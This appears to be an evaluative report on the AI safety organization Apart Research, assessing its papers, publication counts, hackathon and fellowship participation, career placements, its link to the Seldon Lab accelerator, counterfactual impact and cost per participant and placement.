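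The claim that Apart had two ICLR orals is harder to confirm. Apart mentioned only one in its November 2025 account. The other is probably *Turning Up the Heat*, a paper on a method for generating creative, coherent text. dblp lists it as an oral, and one of its six authors, Clement Neo, also worked on several Apart projects. This connection to Apart is weaker than DarkBench's, and the paper isn't mainly about AI safety.

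### Early work on the inside of models

Most of Apart's early papers were about mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal parts to explain how it produces its answers. Writing for Apart Research in 2025, Kran attributed this focus to a former research director's interests. He added that Apart's first work, in 2022, was on the psychology of language models.

Two of the interpretability projects began at hackathons. In one of them, "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2", Joseph Miller and Clement Neo identified a single neuron that helps determine when the model writes "an". It has the highest score of the nine posts by or about Apart listed in *Apart Research*, an index of posts on the AI Alignment Forum by Kran, habryka and Hoelscher-Obermaier.

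The other project was Neuron2Graph, a tool that draws a graph of the text patterns that activate a neuron, so researchers don't have to work them out from long lists of examples. Alex Foote, a data scientist, started it at an interpretability hackathon and was lead author of the resulting publication at ICLR 2023. Apart Research presented Neuron2Graph and a related tool, DeepDecipher, as accessible ways to study model internals at scale.

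Apart's fellows also studied model editing, which changes a particular fact in a trained model without retraining it. For example, an edit might make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It is hard to change only that fact, and Apart's work looked at how such edits fail, including cases where they also alter the model's answers about unrelated things. This matters for safety if developers hope to correct dangerous or false knowledge after training, because a test that covers only the edited fact could miss these side effects.

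This work is now mostly of historical interest for Apart. GPT-2 was already an old, small model in 2023, and explaining one of its neurons falls far short of understanding a current system. Apart's teams still do some interpretability research, and one of their papers earned a spotlight at an interpretability workshop in 2025.

### Testing the tests

By 2024, Apart was giving more attention to evaluations and whether they measure what their designers think they do. A common problem is that a model may have seen the questions or answers during training. *Benchmark Inflation*, a 2024 paper that Kran co-wrote, studied how much this raises models' scores.

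The same concern shaped the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, by Anurin and colleagues, which tests how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. Many earlier tests reused challenges from public hacking contests. 3CB has 15 original challenges that cover different types of skill and that models couldn't have memorized. The 2024 scores are no longer useful, because AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems, leaving little doubt that they can hack. Writing original challenges is still a useful idea, though they lose their advantage once they have been public for a while.

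"Rethinking CyberSecEval", also from 2024, critiqued the cybersecurity tests that Meta used for its Llama models. Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, Apart's current CEO, and co-authors used language models to help find weaknesses in the tests. According to Apart Research, they presented the findings to Meta's team at a conference, and the work helped Apart staff get invited to speak on a panel at the EU AI Office's first workshop on evaluations. It isn't clear whether Meta changed its tests as a result.

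DarkBench depends on AI graders, even though Apart had supported earlier work on the problem of relying on them. The Alignment Forum index includes a 2023 post by Simon Lermen and a co-author on the robustness of evaluations graded by models. Eitán Sprejer, now Apart's fellowship lead, co-wrote a more recent post on approximating human preferences with several AI judges.

### What came of the multi-agent Sprint

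The 2023 Sprint with the Cooperative AI Foundation is one of the few for which we can compare the number of submissions with the research they led to. The task was to find new ways in which systems of several AI agents could fail. The 21 submissions led to the two contributions to the foundation's report and to two papers at workshops of NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference.

The multi-agent Sprint produced two workshop papers, or about one for every ten submissions. Across all its hackathons, Apart had received 485 reports by November 2025 and counted 22 peer-reviewed publications by its fellows, or about one for every 22 reports. The Sprint's rate was about twice as high, but with only two papers this could easily be luck. The Sprint also had a partner waiting to use the results, which may have given teams a reason to keep working.

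### How many papers has Apart produced?

Apart's publication counts have risen quickly, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| When reported | Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 6 papers | Papers that fellows published in 2023, three of them at ACL (a language processing conference) or at NeurIPS and ICLR workshops |
| November 2025 | 22 peer-reviewed publications | Work by 105 fellows, with no split between main-conference and workshop papers |
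| October 2026 | 60+ publications | "Publications in AI safety", with no further definition |

Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference. They usually accept shorter or less finished work, and a larger share of submissions, than the main conference does. Apart has sometimes blurred the distinction between workshop and main-conference papers. In its early funding request, it referred to "3 conference papers" from 2023 but elsewhere described them as papers at ACL and in workshop tracks.

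Apart gave clearer results for June to November 2025, when its teams had one paper accepted to the main NeurIPS conference and four to NeurIPS workshops, plus one further acceptance for a project that grew out of a hackathon. Apart listed alumni papers separately, with at least two at the main conference and two at workshops. If those months were typical, most of the 22 peer-reviewed publications are workshop papers.

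The 22 publications come to about one for every five fellows, but fellows work in teams. If each team had two or three people and published at most one paper, roughly 40–60% of teams would have published a peer-reviewed paper.

The jump to more than 60 probably reflects a broader definition. Reaching that total with only peer-reviewed papers would have required almost 40 more in eleven months, after Apart had nearly run out of money and with about four full-time staff at the start. The reported number of fellows also hardly changed, from 105 to "100+". The new total may include preprints, papers by staff or alumni, or Sprint projects that teams published without going through the fellowship. Until Apart lists each paper's venue and authors, the figure of 22 is a better guide to the fellowship's output.

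## How many people and companies has Apart brought into AI safety?

By November 2025 Apart had counted 30 placements, its term for participants who later took a job at an organization it considers relevant. Former participants have also founded at least two organizations that work on AI safety or security, and several thousand more people have tried a Sprint. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this would have happened without Apart, so we can't say how many of the 30 owe their jobs to it.

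### What the totals count

Apart has published running totals several times, often while asking for money. A dash in the table means that it gave no figure.

| Date | Sprints | Participants | Projects | Fellows | Placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 24 | 2 expected |
| May 2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | – | 105 | 26 |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 | 105 | 30 |
| January 2026 | 55 "events" | 6,000+ | – | – | – |
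| October 2026 | 50+ | 8,700+ | 1,700+ | 100+ | – |

The January figures come from the Meetup profile of Apart Research, and its 55 events may include workshops and meetups as well as Sprints.

Apart Research seems to have changed whom it counts as a participant. For a hackathon in December 2022, it reported 11 projects "submitted by 34 participants", so it counted only people who had submitted something. In November 2025, it reported more than 1,000 participants for its Sprint with BlueDot Impact while the event was still running, so most of those must have been sign-ups.

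Many people who sign up never submit anything. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Sprint on AI manipulation drew more than 500 participants and 70 projects, or about seven people per project. Teams are usually smaller than that. At AI Safety México's two hubs in the June 2026 Sprint, only 65 of the 106 people who registered turned up, and there were about three people per project. If teams in the manipulation Sprint were the same size, about 210 people submitted something and more than half of the participants did not.

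Open programs normally lose some participants. EleutherAI, an open AI research group, accepted 142 of more than 500 applicants for a summer research event, and 99 were still active at the end. Unlike that event, though, Sprints are open to anyone.

If teams of two or three produced Apart's 1,700 projects, 3,400 to 5,100 of its 8,700 participants (roughly 40–60%) have submitted work. The number of different people is probably lower, because the same person can enter several Sprints and Apart doesn't say whether it counts repeat participants only once.

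The number of projects more than tripled between November 2025 and October 2026, and Apart Research doesn't explain why. Larger Sprints account for much of the increase. The average Sprint had produced about 11 projects up to November 2025, but three of the Sprints in 2026 produced 70, 216 and 234.

The BlueDot Sprint probably added a couple of hundred more projects. Its 1,000 participants seem to be in the November 2025 total, but its projects came in too late to be counted in the 485. If we move those participants to the later period, Apart gained about 4,700 participants and 1,215 projects in that period, or 3.9 participants per project. That is close to the 4.1 sign-ups per entry that Schipper reported for the September 2026 Sprint. The jump is probably real, although Apart may also have added older projects it had previously missed.

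### Who went on to work in AI safety?

Sami Jawhar is the clearest example of someone getting a job through a Sprint. In March 2024 he took part in a hackathon that Apart ran with the testing group METR. Apart described him, without naming him, as a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, and said METR hired him largely because of the event. METR was using Apart to look for staff at the time, so this is easy to believe. Jawhar also worked on the early version of DarkBench.

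Philip Quirke was an IT professional with no experience in AI before he came to Apart, and he called his time there a "transformation". According to Apart Research, he has since become a research lead at the AI company Martian, managed research at the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, produced five papers and won $90,000 in grants. Luke Marks, now a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the fellowship had moved his career forward by 1.5 to 2 years, so he might have got there later on his own.

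Two other alumni founded organizations. Cameron Tice started Geodesic Research, which studies the safety of the step-by-step reasoning that AI models write before answering. He called applying to an Apart hackathon a turning point in his life. Zainab Ali Majid moved from digital forensics to AI security during the fellowship and then founded Asymmetric Security. Majid wrote that all of this work "traces back to my involvement with Apart". Kran's 2025 list of placements also includes a co-founder of an unnamed AI safety startup valued at $20 million, who may be one of these two.

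Apart chose these cases for a fundraising post, so they are its best results rather than typical ones, but they support Kran's objection to the view that Apart is an "undergraduate talent pipeline". In his 2025 reply for Apart Research, he wrote that most Sprint participants were graduate students or further along, and that about 30–40% were mid-career technical people, though he had not double-checked the numbers. The mix varies by location. Participants at the Mexican hubs were mostly students or early in their careers, and none had published AI safety research.

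Kran also rejected the idea that Apart "just does hackathons". He cited the working hours that went into the later programs and said that 9 to 15 of Apart's researchers had attended each of the three most recent major machine learning conferences. This is a fair answer about how Apart spent its time, but it is less clear that the later programs produced most of the careers, since Apart credits Jawhar's job mainly to a hackathon.

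Kran's list of placements includes METR, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Cooperative AI Foundation, but also HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, and AI for Animals, which focuses mainly on animal welfare. At least four placements were at Martian. The list doesn't separate safety jobs at the large AI companies from jobs making their models more capable, which some people in AI safety would count as a loss.

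But Apart has probably missed some people. It said in November 2025 that it had collected little data on participants at local hubs, and that organizers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had reported several more career changes. The figure of 30 may therefore undercount the alumni working in the field, though it may still overstate how many are there because of Apart.

### Seldon Lab and its companies

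Kran has also supported startups through Seldon Lab, a for-profit accelerator in San Francisco that he founded with Finn Metz. It invests in companies that work on AI security or on tools for checking AI systems, and helps their founders with products, fundraising and governance. Kran and Metz both sit on Apart's board, but Apart has described Seldon's scope as distinct from its own, so Seldon's companies shouldn't count toward Apart's record.

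Four startups took part in the first batch, according to Manifund's *One year of Mox, and fundraising for year 2* (2026). They included Workshop Labs, Lucid Computing and Andon Labs, which builds organizations run by AI agents. Seldon Labs, the company behind the accelerator, reported that its first startups had raised a total of more than $10 million and signed contracts with Anthropic and xAI. A second batch of six was due to present its work in April 2026, and Seldon Lab listed cyber defense and new methods of controlling AI among the batch's projects.

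Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA, asked Kran what difference Seldon had made to its first companies. Kran answered that they had received at least $565,000 of direct investment that they would not have received without Seldon. He also said Seldon had blocked a "predatory investor" and helped the companies become public benefit corporations, which write a public mission into their legal form. He added that Workshop Labs had independently credited Seldon with the success of its funding round, but he gave no amount.

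The $565,000 is less than 6% of the $10 million. The total the companies raised is a poor measure of what Seldon did for them, even if the Workshop Labs round adds a lot to that share. Kran acknowledged that Seldon had less effect on the companies' strategy, because their founders arrived with strong opinions. Apart also played a small part, since Seldon used Apart's network to help the companies hire.

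### Would these people have succeeded anyway?

A reviewer of Apart's funding request on Manifund had raised the same problem in early 2024, asking how a donor could know that someone who got a research job at Oxford after a hackathon or fellowship wouldn't have found something equally impressive without Apart. The reviewer also suspected that Apart might be an unnecessary step, and that funding individuals directly would be more efficient.

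Apart Research replied that a peer-reviewed paper, especially a first-author one, is nearly necessary for most research careers. It also argued that the people it supports are less likely to turn a hackathon project into such a paper on their own. As evidence that papers matter, it said that fellows had spent most of their time in job interviews discussing their Apart projects. Evidence that fellows needed Apart's help was "harder to come by", and for this Apart relied on the fellows' own beliefs.

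We find this only partly convincing. Interviewers may well ask about a candidate's latest project, but a candidate without Apart would have had another one to discuss. Jawhar's case also suggests that a good weekend project can be enough if the employer sees it.

Apart's answer about funding individuals is stronger. It argued that Sprints reveal talented people whom funders would otherwise overlook. Quirke is a good example. He was an IT professional with no record in AI, so a funder would have had little reason to back him, yet he later won grants. People like him may need a program like Apart's before they can get individual funding. Someone who already has a research record and a clear plan might do just as well with a direct grant.

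The fellows' own reports are weak evidence. People are bad at judging what they would have done in other circumstances, and those who found a good job may be especially generous in crediting a program that helped them for free. Apart also picks the best of the people who were already interested in AI safety, and they are the most likely to have entered the field without Apart's help.

Apart's surveys of Sprint participants have similar problems. In its early 2024 funding request, Apart Research reported three results:

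- Participants said they had moved 9.15 percentage points toward working on AI safety.
- 80% said the Sprint was worth at least twice as much as what they would otherwise have done with the time.
- The average rating for how likely they were to recommend the event was 8.6 out of 10.

The request doesn't include the number of people who answered, the exact questions or any later follow-up. People who enjoyed the weekend may have been more likely to respond. At the Bogotá hub in June 2026, 33 people came on Friday and 16 of them answered Apart's survey after the event.

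If the first result means that the average participant became 9.15 percentage points more likely to work on AI safety, then the 1,248 participants up to early 2024 should have led to about 114 extra people in the field. Almost two years later, Apart knew of 30 placements among four times as many participants. It seems more likely that participants were enthusiastic at the end of a weekend and overestimated their chances of entering the field than that the missing placements went unreported or are still to come, though some people may have changed careers without telling Apart and others may still be studying.

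Apart could test its effect better with data it already collects. Judges score every project, so Apart could compare the later careers of people whose teams just got into the Studio or Fellowship with those of people whose teams just missed. The scores are noisy, so luck probably decides many of the close cases, and the two groups should be fairly similar. With so few fellows, the result would be uncertain, but donors would learn more from it than from another set of testimonials.

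### What 30 placements can tell us

Thirty placements equal 0.6% of the 5,000 participants Apart reported in November 2025, or 29% of its 105 fellows. Neither percentage is a success rate, although the first makes Apart look like a failure and the second makes it look fairly successful.

The 5,000 includes many people who only signed up and others who only wanted to try a weekend of research. The 105 leaves out people who found a job after a Sprint without becoming fellows, though Apart may count them as placements. Both groups include recent participants who had not had time to change careers. Calculating a proper rate would require tracking everyone who entered the Fellowship in a given period and reporting how many worked in AI safety a year later, and how many of those already did at the start.

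MATS, a selective mentoring program for AI safety researchers, has published something closer to this. About five months after the extension phase of its spring 2024 program, 61% of scholars were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Three-quarters had published their results in some form, and 57% of those (about 43% of all scholars) had work accepted at a conference.

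MATS's higher percentage could reflect selection as much as training, so it doesn't mean that MATS is twice as effective as Apart. The 36 scholars in MATS's extension had already got through a competitive program, while Apart's fellows work part-time and often keep another job. MATS probably starts with people who are closer to a career in AI safety. The more useful difference is that MATS surveyed a defined group after a set time.

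No one seems to have independently evaluated Apart's effect on careers. The closest is an analysis of 647 people from nine AI safety fellowships, 52 of them from Apart, but it didn't estimate the fellowships' effects. Nine of the 52, or 17%, did another fellowship after Apart's, compared with 7% for MATS and 11% across all nine programs. Only six had done one before. This fits with Apart being an early step for people from outside the field, but nine is a small number and the sample covers only about half of Apart's fellows.

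### What does it cost?

Apart estimates that a 300-person Sprint would cost $12,500, or $42 per participant. The costs implied by its May 2025 appeal were higher, at almost $17,000 per Sprint and $67 per participant. If "participant" means a sign-up and people submit projects at the September 2026 rate, the $12,500 Sprint would produce about 72 projects, at roughly $170 each.

In-person hubs add to this. The Bogotá hub cost $104 per person, or $137 for each person who submitted a report. The two Mexican hubs cost only about $35 per attendee, because universities and the state government provided free venues. The June 2026 Sprint's 17 hubs would have cost about $19,000 in total at the Mexican average and $58,000 at Bogotá's level, so $12,500 can't cover a Sprint of that kind. These figures exclude the organizers' unpaid time.

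Apart estimates that a Studio place costs $1,000 and a Fellowship place costs $5,000, excluding donated computing worth at least as much again. Apart also pays for many people who don't become fellows to find those who do. If 40% of Studio participants continue, Apart pays for two and a half Studio places per fellow. Including those places and a share of the Sprint costs, each fellow costs roughly $8,000 to $12,000, before the donated computing.

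Apart said that larger groups would bring these averages down, and that a Sprint could take two or three times as many people for little extra money. This is plausible for an online event, where the main additional work is judging. The Fellowship seems harder to expand as cheaply, since each team needs a project manager.

The cost per placement is more uncertain. Apart reported two expected placements in early 2024 and 26 by May 2025, which suggests about 18 a year. It raised about $680,000 in the year before its 2025 appeal, which works out to a little under $40,000 per placement. This estimate assigns all of that money to placements, although Apart also produced research and ran events for partners. If half of these people would have found similar jobs without Apart, each additional person in the field cost nearly $80,000.
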